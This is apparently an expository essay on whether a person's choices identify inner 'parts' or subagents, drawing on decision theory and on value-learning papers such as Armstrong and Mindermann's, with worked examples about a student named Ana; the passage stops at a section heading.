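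Wentworth's own two members do have ties, though. The pepperoni member doesn't care whether a pizza without pepperoni has mushrooms, but in the strict committee the same member prefers mushrooms to plain cheese. Both committees fit the person's choices if a swap goes through whenever no member loses and at least one gains. So the choices don't show whether the pepperoni member also likes mushrooms a bit.

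Things get worse with three options that a person never trades for one another. Suppose the university assigns Ana an elective in chemistry, music or history, and she refuses to switch whichever one she gets. A two-member committee has to disagree about every pair, so one member's ranking must be the reverse of the other's. Three options have six strict rankings, which form three such pairs:

| One part | The other part | Nobody's last choice |
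|---|---|---|
| chemistry, music, history | history, music, chemistry | music |
| chemistry, history, music | music, history, chemistry | history |
| music, chemistry, history | history, chemistry, music | chemistry |

These committees refuse exactly the same swaps, but they describe different people. In the first, no part of Ana wants music most, while in each of the others some part does. A tutor who wants to avoid giving any part its worst outcome would also place Ana differently depending on the committee, in music under the first, history under the second and chemistry under the third.

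Larger committees can also produce the same choices. Suppose one part ranks chemistry first, then music, then history. A second ranks music first, then history, then chemistry, and a third ranks history first, then chemistry, then music. For any two electives, at least one part objects to swapping the first for the second, and at least one objects to the reverse. With this committee, each elective is one part's favorite and another's last choice, so the tutor has no compromise to recommend.

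Ana's choices might not require a committee. A single Ana who values all three electives equally and finds switching slightly annoying would choose the same way from these menus. The same explanation works for the pizza if each topping adds 1 to its value and any switch subtracts 0.5. But extra options can rule this explanation out. Suppose Ana would swap chemistry for chemistry with a better teacher, and swap that for chemistry with a better teacher and no exam, but wouldn't swap any of the three for music or music for any of them. Each improvement must be worth more than the annoyance of switching, so the best and worst versions of chemistry must differ in value by more than twice that annoyance. Her refusal to swap to or from music would mean that music's value differs from each of theirs by no more than the annoyance of one switch, which is impossible.

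Wentworth also covers preferences that depend on how a person reached their current situation. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He splits "New York" into two hidden states, one for each route, then looks for a committee of utility maximizers over the enlarged set of states. He says human behavior seems highly path-dependent, and so hypothesizes that people approximate such a committee in most situations.

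That may be right, but his argument shows only that some committee fits. It gives no reason to think the committee's members are the ones a person would name if asked about their inner conflicts. Even if Ana is a committee, she might not be the one in the first row.

Unanimity is also a demanding rule. One commenter on the post thought that a majority or plurality of subagents would be more realistic for people who suffer from akrasia. Another replied that people don't literally need unanimous agreement, and only appear to if one ignores subagents too weak to block the decision at hand. Ignoring weak subagents makes the model more plausible as psychology, but it also lets the modeler decide which parts count on each occasion, which can only increase the number of committees that fit.

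### What gambles add to a committee

We can learn more by offering Ana gambles. Suppose each part in the first row of the table values its favorite elective at 2, music at 1.5 and its last choice at 0. A coin toss between chemistry and history is worth 1 to both parts, so Ana would give it up for a guaranteed place in music. In each of the other two rows, music is some part's last choice, so that part would veto the swap. This offer therefore distinguishes the first committee from the other two.

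The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) worked out how much would remain open if Ana faced every possible gamble and her committee's members all maximized expected utility. Two such committees accept the same swaps between gambles exactly when their members' utility functions generate the same *closed convex cone*. This cone contains the members' utility functions, all constant functions, every sum of non-negative multiples of these, and the limits of such sums. The constants are included because adding 10 to all of a part's utilities doesn't change what it prefers.

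The choices fix the cone, but they don't fix which members of it sit on the committee. Write the utilities of the two parts in the first row for chemistry, music and history, in that order:

$$u_1 = (2,\ 1.5,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = (0,\ 1.5,\ 2), \qquad u_1 + u_2 = (2,\ 3,\ 2).$$

The sum lies in the cone, so we can add a third part with these utilities. It never casts a deciding veto, because it accepts any swap that both original parts accept. But the third part likes music best, and neither of the original parts does. No gamble offered to Ana could therefore show whether she has only the original two parts or all three.

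The original two parts lie on the edges of the cone, so neither is a combination of other utilities in it. Any finite committee that fits Ana's choices must therefore include both, up to a change of scale and an added constant. Her choices between gambles identify her most extreme parts, but not whether she has moderate ones in between.

### Parts that pool their odds

A part on Wentworth's committee can block a swap but has no say in how often Ana does things. *Logarithmic pooling* gives each part a graded influence. It combines probability distributions by multiplying them, each raised to its weight, and rescaling the result to sum to one. If the parts have distributions $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ that sum to one, the whole person has the distribution

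$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where $Z$ is the number that does the rescaling.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use this rule to describe agents made of agents. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes that gives more probability to the outcomes the agent favors. This comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and acts to make the predictions come true. A part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the part gives it, so pooling amounts to averaging the parts' utilities and turning the average back into probabilities. They write mainly about neural networks, but their examples of subagents include a person's desires to eat, sleep and play.

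Suppose Ana spends her free hours on work, rest and play in the ratio 4:2:1, and that she has two parts with equal weights. To pool two parts, we multiply their numbers for each activity and take square roots. All three of these pairs produce Ana:

| One part (work : rest : play) | The other part | Product | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 : 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 : 1 | 16 : 4 : 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| 2 : 4 : 1 | 8 : 1 : 1 | 16 : 4 : 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
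| 1 : 1 : 4 | 64 : 16 : 1 | 64 : 16 : 4 | 8 : 4 : 2 |

The last row comes to 8:4:2, which is the same ratio as 4:2:1.

In the first row, Ana has a part devoted to work and a part that wants rest. In the second, both parts prefer work to play, though one of them likes rest even better. Only the last row has a part that ranks play first, so a counselor who thought Ana was neglecting a playful side of herself would be right only under that division.

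Whether the parts agree on the order of the activities also depends on how we divide Ana. If we split her into 5:2:1 and 16:10:5, both parts rank work first, rest second and play last, as Ana does. If we split her into 32:64:1 and 8:1:16, one part ranks rest first, the other ranks play first, and both rank work second, even though Ana works more than she does anything else.

Smaller menus don't help distinguish these divisions. If Ana can't work today, each part keeps its ratio of rest to play, and so does the pool. The predicted chance that she rests is then two in three under every division. Their predictions also match for every other menu drawn from the three activities.

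None of this depends on the particular numbers. For two equal weights, we can pick any distribution $Q$ that gives every activity some probability as the first part, and let the second part be proportional to $P^2/Q$. The $Q$ cancels when we multiply the parts. With unequal weights, the exponents change but the method is the same.

Lee and colleagues prove the general case in their Theorem 11. If an agent gives each of finitely many outcomes a positive probability, it can be split into any number of parts from two upward, with any weights, as long as at least two weights are above zero. The parts can be chosen so that they pool to the agent but all differ from one another and from the agent. Lee and colleagues call such a split substantive rather than duplicative, because each part can have a different outlook.

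Theorem 12 goes further by letting the modeler choose some of the parts in advance. Suppose a modeler gives Ana one part devoted to playing the accordion and another that wants her to join a cult. As long as Ana and both parts give every outcome some probability, however small, the modeler can keep these parts fixed, add at least two more, and reproduce Ana's original probabilities exactly. The modeler can also choose the weights in advance, provided that at least one fixed part and at least one new part have nonzero weight.

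So under logarithmic pooling, we learn almost nothing about Ana's behavior from the claim that "some part of Ana wants to join a cult." The part with the ratio 64:16:1 seems to exist only to undo the playful part's influence, so it seems fair to call it a cheat. But one could also say that the part with the ratio 16:1:1 exists to undo the influence of the part that wants rest. To reject one and keep the other, a modeler needs evidence beyond the choices, or a reason to prefer certain kinds of parts.

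Lee and colleagues caution that their results don't require the components to be interpretable by humans, or identifiable as particular circuits or personas inside a trained model. The theorems are about which distributions multiply together to give another distribution, and they don't show that a person or a network contains anything corresponding to the factors.

Every set of parts that produces Ana's choices must match her preferences on average. For any two activities, the strength of a part's preference for one over the other is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities it gives them. The weighted average of these strengths across the parts must equal Ana's own. Each part may therefore differ from Ana in any direction, provided that the other parts offset the difference. If Ana chooses work more often than play, at least one part must prefer work to play, since numbers that are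 all zero or negative can't have a positive average. Her choices don't determine whether any part prefers play to work.

Probabilities of zero do restrict which parts a person could have. Any part with positive weight can veto an activity by giving it a probability of exactly zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. So if Ana sometimes rests, none of her parts with positive weight rules out resting, and if she never gambles, at least one of them must rule out gambling.

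How Ana is divided also affects whether the parts benefit from belonging to her. Lee and colleagues count a part as better off if its expected utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own. By this measure, every part in the table above loses, but in the split into 5:2:1 and 16:10:5, the second part gains. On its own it would work about 52 percent of the time, but Ana works 57 percent of the time, so it gets its preferred outcome more often. Lee and colleagues also prove that all the parts can gain at once only if there are at least three outcomes.

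### What can we say about "some part"?

Two divisions may disagree about whether some part of Ana holds a given preference, and how often they do depends on the combination rule and the kind of preference. In the table, we assume that we know Ana's choices from every menu that contains no gambles, and that rankings are strict for the first two rules.

| Rule | Does some part prefer x to y? | Does some part rank x first? | How many parts? |
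|---|---|---|---|
| One part in charge at random | Yes, if she ever picks x when only x and y are available | Yes, if she ever picks x from the full menu | Often open |
| Unanimity | Yes, unless she would swap x for y | Often open | At least the order dimension |
| Logarithmic pooling | Yes, if she picks x more often than y; otherwise open | Open, even for her most frequent choice | Any number from two up |

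With random control or unanimity, a modeler can safely make claims about one pair of options at a time. For example, we know that some part of Ana prefers sleeping in to visiting her parents because we have seen her sleep in when those were the only options. Claims that combine several pairs are riskier, such as the claim that the part that loves guitar also prefers to sleep in. With logarithmic pooling, even many claims about a single pair are uncertain.

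To use the table, a modeler has to know which rule applies, and Ana's choices may not be enough to determine it. Take her 4:2:1 ratio again, but suppose that one part at a time is in charge. We can match her behavior by drawing a ranking of the activities at random. We draw first place in the ratio 4:2:1, then draw second place from the two remaining activities in proportion to their numbers, and put the remaining activity last. On a day without work, she still rests two times out of three, as she does under the pool, and the two models also agree on every other menu.

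Because there are only three options, these are the only probabilities over rankings that fit. Under them, a part that ranks play first is in charge one time in seven. So under this rule Ana must have a part that likes play best, but under logarithmic pooling she may have none, even though her behavior is exactly the same.

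## When do choices identify the parts, and under what assumptions?

How much Ana's choices reveal about her parts depends on what a modeler assumes in advance. Some models allow so many arrangements of parts that they can fit any choices. Others have enough structure that only one of the arrangements they allow fits her choices.

### A different part for every menu

A diner orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. No single ranking explains both orders, because someone who always picks the best option on a menu will pick it again from any smaller menu that contains it. Economists call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) takes this example from Luce and Raiffa and explains the orders with two rankings. One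 applies when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they aren't, perhaps because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen.

In the model of Kalai and colleagues, any ranking can determine the choice from any menu. A list of rankings explains a person's choices if her pick from each menu is the best option on it according to at least one ranking on the list. Such a list always exists, since we can write one ranking for each option with that option on top. They prove that for $N$ options, $N-1$ rankings are enough, whatever the person chooses.

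Ana's four ways to spend a Saturday show why. Suppose that her choices aren't random this time, and that she plays guitar when all four are available. An option she turns down on that menu, such as sleeping in, can go second in three rankings, each headed by one of the other options (here guitar, studying and visiting her parents). If she picks one of those three from some menu, the ranking headed by it explains her choice. If she sleeps in, at least one of the three must be unavailable, and sleeping in is the best available option in the ranking headed by that one.

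Ana can choose from her eleven menus in 15,552 ways if she doesn't pick sleeping in when all four options are open, and the same three parts fit every one of them. We could also have started with studying, which she turns down too. The three parts would then have guitar, sleeping in and her parents as their favorites, and the part that likes studying best would be gone.

Kalai and colleagues propose looking for the shortest list of rankings that explains a person's choices, and treating an explanation as more meaningful the fewer rankings it uses. The share of possible choice patterns over $N$ options that fewer than $N-1$ rankings can explain shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, and their bound implies that with 20 options it is already below 2 in 1,000. If two rankings explained all of someone's choices among 20 options, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

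But the shortest list can be a poor guide to what moves the person. One of Amartya Sen's examples is a tea party guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. No single ranking explains this, but with four slices, two rankings do (from best to worst):

- second-largest, largest, smallest, third-largest
- third-largest, smallest, largest, second-largest

With $N$ slices, the shortest list has $\log_2 N$ rankings, rounded up. The obvious explanation is that one guest likes cake but doesn't want to look greedy, and the two rankings don't resemble that explanation. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale. With many candidates, the shortest list for this voter is nearly as long as possible, but a balance between two opposed motives may explain the choices better.

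A single ranking can also explain choices that seem to come from two motives. Suppose someone buys the most ethical coffee in the shop if it is ethical enough, and otherwise buys the tastiest. One ranking describes her choices, with coffees above the ethical bar first, in order of ethics, and the rest after them, in order of taste. If she instead buys the most ethical coffee unless it tastes too bad, in which case she buys the tastiest, her choices will typically violate IIA, so no single ranking can describe them.

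### Fixing the combination rule

This model doesn't specify which part decides on which menu, but a definite rule for combining the parts' preferences typically doesn't remove the flexibility. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine usually gets no testable predictions without a limit on the number of selves.

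They study rules in which the menu can affect how the selves' utilities combine. If a rule only added up fixed utilities, every option would have one total, and the person would act on a single ranking however many selves she had. In one simple menu-dependent rule, which we have already met, the part with the most at stake decides, meaning the part with the largest gap between its best and worst dishes. Suppose a thrifty part of the diner rates chicken 5 and steak 0, while a gourmet part rates chicken 0 and steak 4. The thrifty part has the larger gap, 5 against 4, so the diner orders chicken. Now add frog's legs, which the thrifty part rates 2 and the gourmet part rates −2. The gourmet part's gap grows to 6 while the thrifty part's stays at 5, so the gourmet part decides and the diner orders steak.

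Ambrus and Rozen had already reported, in *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), that finitely many selves can produce any pattern of choice under any rule in the class they studied. The number of selves needed grows in proportion to how often the person violates IIA. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), Ambrus and Rozen put it at no more than five selves per violation in all but exceptional cases, provided that the rule is *scale-invariant* (roughly, multiplying every self's utilities by the same number makes no difference). Someone with ten violations would then need at most about fifty selves.

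So we learn nothing about Ana's behavior if we are told only that she is several selves who combine their preferences by such a rule, but we may learn a lot if we are told that she is exactly two. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information on the number of selves. Researchers can count the people in a household, but the number of selves in a single person is part of what they were hoping to find out.

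Choices don't always determine the rule for combining the parts' views either. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) studies people who may find several options on a menu acceptable, or none. An option might count as acceptable if at least one part endorses it, or only if more than half of the parts do. The model is testable because it predicts that an acceptable option stays acceptable when the menu shrinks. But the paper proves that both rules fit exactly the same behavior, as does a rule with any other fixed threshold below 100 percent.

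We can turn the first rule into the second by adding a part. Suppose Ana has two parts and accepts any plan that at least one of them endorses. If we add a third part that endorses everything and require a majority, a plan still needs only one vote from the original two, so Ana accepts exactly the same plans as before. The two rules typically differ in the smallest number of parts they need, but to use that difference we would again have to know how many parts there are.

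### Restricting the rankings

Limits on what the parts can want are more effective. A random utility model meets Turansick's condition for a unique distribution over rankings when no two rankings in use have the same group of options at the top but order both that group and the options below it differently. Ana's guitar and study parts break this condition, so her choices didn't show whether the guitar part would rather sleep in or see her parents.

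When the condition holds, no other random utility model fits the data. The modeler can still get a unique answer if it fails by making a further assumption, such as that the parts lie along a line. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017) studied random utility models with this property, called *single-crossing*. For Ana, we might order the activities by effort, with studying above guitar and visiting her parents above sleeping in. Her parts then run from the most energetic to the most tired. For any two activities, a more energetic part may prefer the harder one while a more tired part prefers the easier one, but never the reverse.

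When Ana can either study or play guitar, she does each half the time, so the more energetic half of her parts must be the ones that study. When she can either sleep in or visit her parents, she again does each half the time, so the more energetic half must be the ones that visit. The part that loves guitar therefore prefers sleeping in to visiting her parents. The same reasoning works for any single-crossing model, because the probabilities on each menu determine where along the line of parts the choice switches from one option to the next.

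But suppose Ana plays guitar in a band, and another modeler orders the activities by how sociable they are. Guitar now ranks above studying, and visiting her parents still ranks above sleeping. The more sociable half of her parts chooses guitar and visiting her parents, so the part that prefers guitar to studying also prefers seeing her parents to sleeping. Each modeler finds exactly one division that fits, but the two divisions contradict each other. Ana's choice frequencies are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether effort or sociability is the right ordering.

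### One system that deliberates and one that doesn't

Another way to get uniqueness is to give the two parts different jobs. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, combine a deliberate system that always takes the best option with an automatic system that picks at random. The deliberate system is in control with probability $\alpha$, so the chance that the person picks $x$ from a menu $S$ is

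$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}(x \text{ is best in } S).$$

The last term is $\alpha$ if $x$ is the best option on the menu and zero otherwise. The weight $w(x)$ reflects how readily the automatic system picks $x$, perhaps because $x$ is familiar or stands out. Ranking the options by $w$ can give a different order from the deliberate ranking.

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if a person's choice probabilities fit this formula, they fit it with only one $\alpha$, one ranking and one set of weights (scaled to sum to one). Menus of two and three options are enough to recover all of them. To see how, take three of Ana's activities, with probabilities from one of their examples:

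| Menu | Study | Guitar | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, guitar | 2/5 | 3/5 | |
| Study, sleep | 2/5 | | 3/5 |
| Guitar, sleep | | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| All three | 11/35 | 12/35 | 12/35 |

Choices from menus of two aren't enough to identify the deliberate ranking. Ana may play guitar more often than she studies because she prefers it on reflection, or because it comes to mind more easily. Adding a third option makes it possible to tell which. If the automatic system acted alone, adding sleep to the menu would leave the odds of studying against guitar unchanged, since both would lose the same proportion of their share. But the highest-ranked option on the menu also gets a fixed bonus of $\alpha$. Adding sleep raises Ana's odds of studying against guitar from 2:3 to 11:12, so studying must be getting the bonus. Adding studying to a menu of guitar and sleep lowers the odds of guitar against sleep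 from 3:2 to 1:1, because guitar loses the bonus to studying. The deliberate ranking is therefore study, guitar, sleep.

When studying is available and gets the bonus, Ana is equally likely to play guitar or sleep, so those two have equal weights. When only those two are available, she plays guitar with probability $(1-\alpha)/2 + \alpha = 3/5$, which gives $\alpha = 1/5$. When all three are available, she studies slightly less often than she plays guitar, even with the bonus. Working backwards from those probabilities gives weights of 1:3:3 for studying, guitar and sleep.

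On every menu in the table that includes studying, Ana picks it least often, although her deliberate system likes it best. In the full example, visiting her parents also has a weight of 3, and the deliberate system ranks it last. The model then predicts that with all four options, Ana will study 28 percent of the time and choose each of the others 24 percent of the time. Studying would become her most frequent choice, even though it is her least frequent on every smaller menu that offers it. Her choices could easily prove this prediction wrong, which couldn't happen with a model that fits any pattern of choices.

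Masatlioglu and Vu also fit the model to an experiment by Roelofsma and Read (2000), in which 88 people made pairwise choices among 7 Dutch guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. With four free parameters and $\alpha$ estimated at 0.625, the model has an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.95. The standard logit model, which is the automatic system alone, has an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.45. A more flexible alternative with eight parameters has 0.89, though it ties with the dual-system model on a second measure of fit.

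The model's impressive fit is little evidence that the choices identify the systems. The experiment had no menus of three options, so the method for recovering the ranking doesn't apply. Masatlioglu and Vu instead assumed that the deliberate system prefers earlier payments. The frequencies also come from many people rather than one person choosing repeatedly. If 62.5 percent of participants had deliberated throughout, at least that many should have taken the earlier payment in all six questions, but only 18 percent did. Either individuals switched between systems from one question to the next, or the participants had more varied preferences than the model allows.

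### The same Saturdays with six selves

Varied preferences can reproduce the dual-system data exactly. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that their model is a special case of the random utility model. The deliberate system has one ranking. We can replace the automatic system with a lottery over rankings, as we did earlier for Ana's 4:2:1 ratio. With the weights 1:3:3, the result is six selves, each perfectly consistent, who are in charge this often:

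| Ranking, best to worst | Times in charge, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Study, guitar, sleep | 9 |
| Study, sleep, guitar | 2 |
| Guitar, study, sleep | 3 |
| Guitar, sleep, study | 9 |
| Sleep, study, guitar | 3 |
| Sleep, guitar, study | 9 |

These are the only numbers that give every probability in the earlier table, because there are only three options. So only one dual-system model and one population of selves fit the data. In the dual-system model, Ana prefers studying whenever she thinks about it, but an automatic system interferes. In the population of selves, nothing interferes, and the selves who like studying best are in charge slightly less often than those who prefer guitar or those who prefer sleep.

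If we add Ana's parents as a fourth option, all 24 rankings have some chance of being in charge. Many different populations then fit the same probabilities, but the dual-system parameters are still unique. So the same data can identify Ana's parts within one family of models and not within another.

Someone who settles on the dual-system family still has to interpret it, and Masatlioglu and Vu offer several readings of their formula. A person may choose well when she remembers her past experience with the options, which happens with probability $\alpha$, and pick at random otherwise. She may have two selves, one that picks the best option and one that prefers to mix. Or someone may have recommended a ranking to her, which she follows with probability $\alpha$. On this last reading, "study, guitar, sleep" could be Ana's tutor's ranking. A helper who recovered it from Ana's choices wouldn't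 know whether it was her own considered view or advice she takes one time in five.

### What weaker assumptions leave open

A modeler who assumes less about the parts can infer less about them from the same choices. For example, the dual-system model assumes that the deliberate system is in control equally often on every menu. Letting $\alpha$ vary across menus seems more realistic, since long menus take more effort to think through. Suppose that Ana picks each of her three activities a third of the time when all are available. In pairs, she picks studying over guitar, guitar over sleep, and sleep over studying, each three times in four. Masatlioglu and Vu show that if $\alpha$ can vary, at least three deliberate rankings fit these choices: study, guitar, sleep; guitar, sleep, study; and sleep, study, guitar. For any two activities, these rankings disagree about which comes first, so we can't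 infer from her choices which one she prefers on reflection.

Assuming that both systems order the options in the same way makes the ranking unique again. Ana's deliberate ranking is then the order of how often she picks each option from a menu. The assumption may be reasonable for an expert with good intuitions, but it is odd for Ana, because it rules out the kind of conflict that made us divide her into two systems.

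Richer data can replace some assumptions. In Eyster, Li and Ridout's *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2022), Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, but a snowstorm hits on the day. He values the game at $180 and the drive through the snow at −$200, so he should stay home. But he can justify having bought the ticket if he persuades himself that the game is worth at least $300. He goes if this justification makes up more than a sixth of the weight in his total utility. With a free ticket, he would have nothing to justify and would stay home.

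Eyster and colleagues prove that choices can identify both Bob's actual utility and the full set of alternative preferences he is willing to adopt, up to the usual rescaling of utilities. They don't restrict these preferences in advance, but they need to observe him choose among menus of gambles, learn something new, and then choose a gamble from the menu he picked. They also assume that their account of rationalization is right and that Bob's options for rationalizing are limited. If he could always persuade himself that nothing matters, he would behave just like someone who never rationalizes.

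Choices can also identify one part's ranking fully and the other's only partly. In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) give a person two rankings and a rule for which one applies to each menu. Suppose the same part of Ana makes every choice between two options, while either part may choose from larger menus. Her choices from pairs then reveal that part's entire ranking. Say it ranks guitar first, then studying, sleep and her parents. If she studies when guitar, studying and sleep are available, the other part must have decided, and it must prefer studying to both alternatives. Her choices may not reveal whether it prefers guitar to sleep or where it ranks her parents.

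Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also study a rule in which each part ranks the other's favorite, and the favorite ranked higher is chosen. If they tie, both are acceptable. Ana's familiar pair of divisions produces the same choices under this rule too. The two parts both rank guitar and studying above sleep and her parents, and they disagree only about the order inside each group. Knowing which part holds which order in one group doesn't reveal which part holds which order in the other. Three such groups in dispute would allow four divisions, and each further group would double the number. Her choices identify both rankings only if the parts disagree within a single group or not at all.

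## How does this go beyond the problem of separating values from mistakes?

AI researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which Ana has only one part and an observer tries to separate what she values from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Her behavior alone isn't enough to do this. An observer who divides her into several parts has the same problem, and must also choose among different divisions that all fit her behavior. This second problem remains even if none of the parts ever makes a mistake.

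### One policy, every possible reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a *planner–reward pair*. The reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, depending on how much the person wants it. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. The pair fits someone with policy $\pi$ if

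$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Setting an alarm and then pressing snooze is therefore compatible with Ana wanting to study, wanting to sleep, or wanting something unrelated to either.

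A helper who doesn't know the reward function can't rule out doing badly either. A policy's *regret* is how much less reward it gets than the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the largest gap between the best and worst policies under any reward function is 5. Negating that reward function swaps its best and worst policies, and any policy's regrets under the two functions add up to 5, so at least one of them is 2.5 or more. If the 5 is the difference between getting Ana up and letting her sleep, a helper who always gets her up has a regret of either 0 or 5, while one who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 2.5 under both functions.

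### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

Most of these planners look absurd, so it is natural to look for the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Unfortunately, some of the absurd pairs are very simple. Suppose Ana's policy is to set the alarm in the evening and press snooze at six. These three pairs all fit:

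| Pair | What Ana wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing. Every action has reward 0 | She sets the alarm and then snoozes, whatever she wants |
| Greedy | To set the alarm in the evening and snooze at six. Each has reward 1, and everything else 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | Not to do those two things. Each has reward −1, and everything else 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

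For any pair that fits Ana, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so all three are nearly as simple as possible.

Every pair of planner and reward also has a mirror image, made by flipping the sign of the reward and reversing the planner. On the reasonable view, Ana wants to study and acts accordingly except when she is groggy. In the mirror image, she wants to avoid studying and works against her own wishes except when she is groggy. She sets the alarm to thwart her wish to avoid studying, and at six her grogginess lets her act on that wish. The two flips add a few symbols to the description, so the mirror image is almost exactly as simple as the original.

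Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest if we also count a program's running time, and that the other two do as well under an extra assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but still allows a modeler to use the greedy pair in some situations and the indifferent pair in the rest.

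To show that a search for simplicity leads away from the truth, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, but they only conjecture this. They argue that a reasonable pair has to contain much detail about human bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the planner has to account for both effects. They add that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and within one person, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality haven't produced a simple recipe.

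Many people expect simplicity to favor the real laws of physics, although the same reasoning seems to show that it can't find them. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and this split also allows degenerate pairs. The universe could begin empty, with laws that list everything that happens next, or the initial conditions could contain the whole history and the laws could do nothing. Their reason for still expecting simplicity to work is that the shortest way to write out the history uses the real laws. A degenerate pair has to include the history, so it is slightly longer. The reasonable account of Ana may be very complicated, but her policy is too, so the account might likewise be the shortest way to generate it.

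I wouldn't rule this out, but there is reason to doubt it. A reasonable account determines how far Ana falls short of her own wishes in every situation. The degenerate pairs make this trivial, because they treat her as always right or always wrong. If no short calculation gets from her policy to her shortfalls, the reasonable account must be longer than the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is some evidence that none exists. Even if the shortest program contains the right planner and reward function, flipping the signs of both makes it only a few symbols longer, and a change of programming language could reverse a difference that small.

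### Why the choice between pairs matters

If two accounts of Ana's preferences predict the same behavior, no observation can change their relative probability. But an AI that maximizes one of them may act very differently from an AI that maximizes the other. The choice between equivalent theories matters less in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Again, no observation could change the relative probability of the two theories, but a physicist can use either one to predict an orbit.

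A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day. An AI might infer that they would rather not but can't wake up without it. But the AI could equally classify *not taking heroin* as the mistake, because a person who tried heroin would then act like someone who wants it. Both theories can predict the same behavior if each is paired with a suitable model of human irrationality.

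*Kulveit's test* counts a part of a person as an agent if describing it that way is short and efficient. This test is of limited use to a helper. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that Dennett's intentional stance is for predicting what someone will do, while a helper ascribes preferences in order to satisfy them. A description can predict someone's behavior very well and still be useless for satisfying their preferences.

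Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that can't be learned by observing behavior. An example is "Ana's choices in the first minute after waking are unreliable." People make such assumptions all the time without noticing. If a beginner at chess loses her queen on the fourth move, hardly anyone concludes that she wanted to lose it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people who agree about each other's mistakes must share some normative assumptions.

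Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and research showing that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. If we let Ana decide which of her choices were mistakes, her answer might depend on what we had just asked her.

### Writing the biases in advance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already shown what an observer can infer with some assumptions of this kind. The paper's program allows for false beliefs, somewhat random actions, and hyperbolic discounting of the future, either naive or sophisticated. It works out which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases make the observed actions likely.

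In one of their scenarios, a woman takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. If she is naive about her own discounting, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have walked on. Another woman reaches the cafe by a long detour that avoids the donut store, perhaps to protect herself from temptation. But if there is a closed noodle shop on her route, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

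The program also analyzed the behavior of someone who ate at a donut store twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A version that left out time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues presented the same three episodes to 50 people, 54 percent of the answers favored the cafe, with a reported margin of error of 7 points either way. That is too close to show that people lean toward the cafe, but it does suggest that they don't just count meals. If they did, nearly everyone would have said donuts.

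In another experiment, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the two women's routes without telling them what either woman liked or knew. People came up with a range of explanations, and false beliefs and simple preferences were more popular than temptation. The woman who went into the donut store may have wanted donuts all along and not known about a closer store, in which case she never gave in to temptation.

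The program can draw conclusions only because its designers chose in advance which biases a person may have, and those choices are normative assumptions. Human judges then provided the standard for testing it, so a good score means that the program's assumptions match the judges'. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority for further work. Their program also gives each person a single utility function, so it can't represent the hypothesis that one part of the woman wanted the cafe and another wanted donuts.

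### When the observer knows the planner

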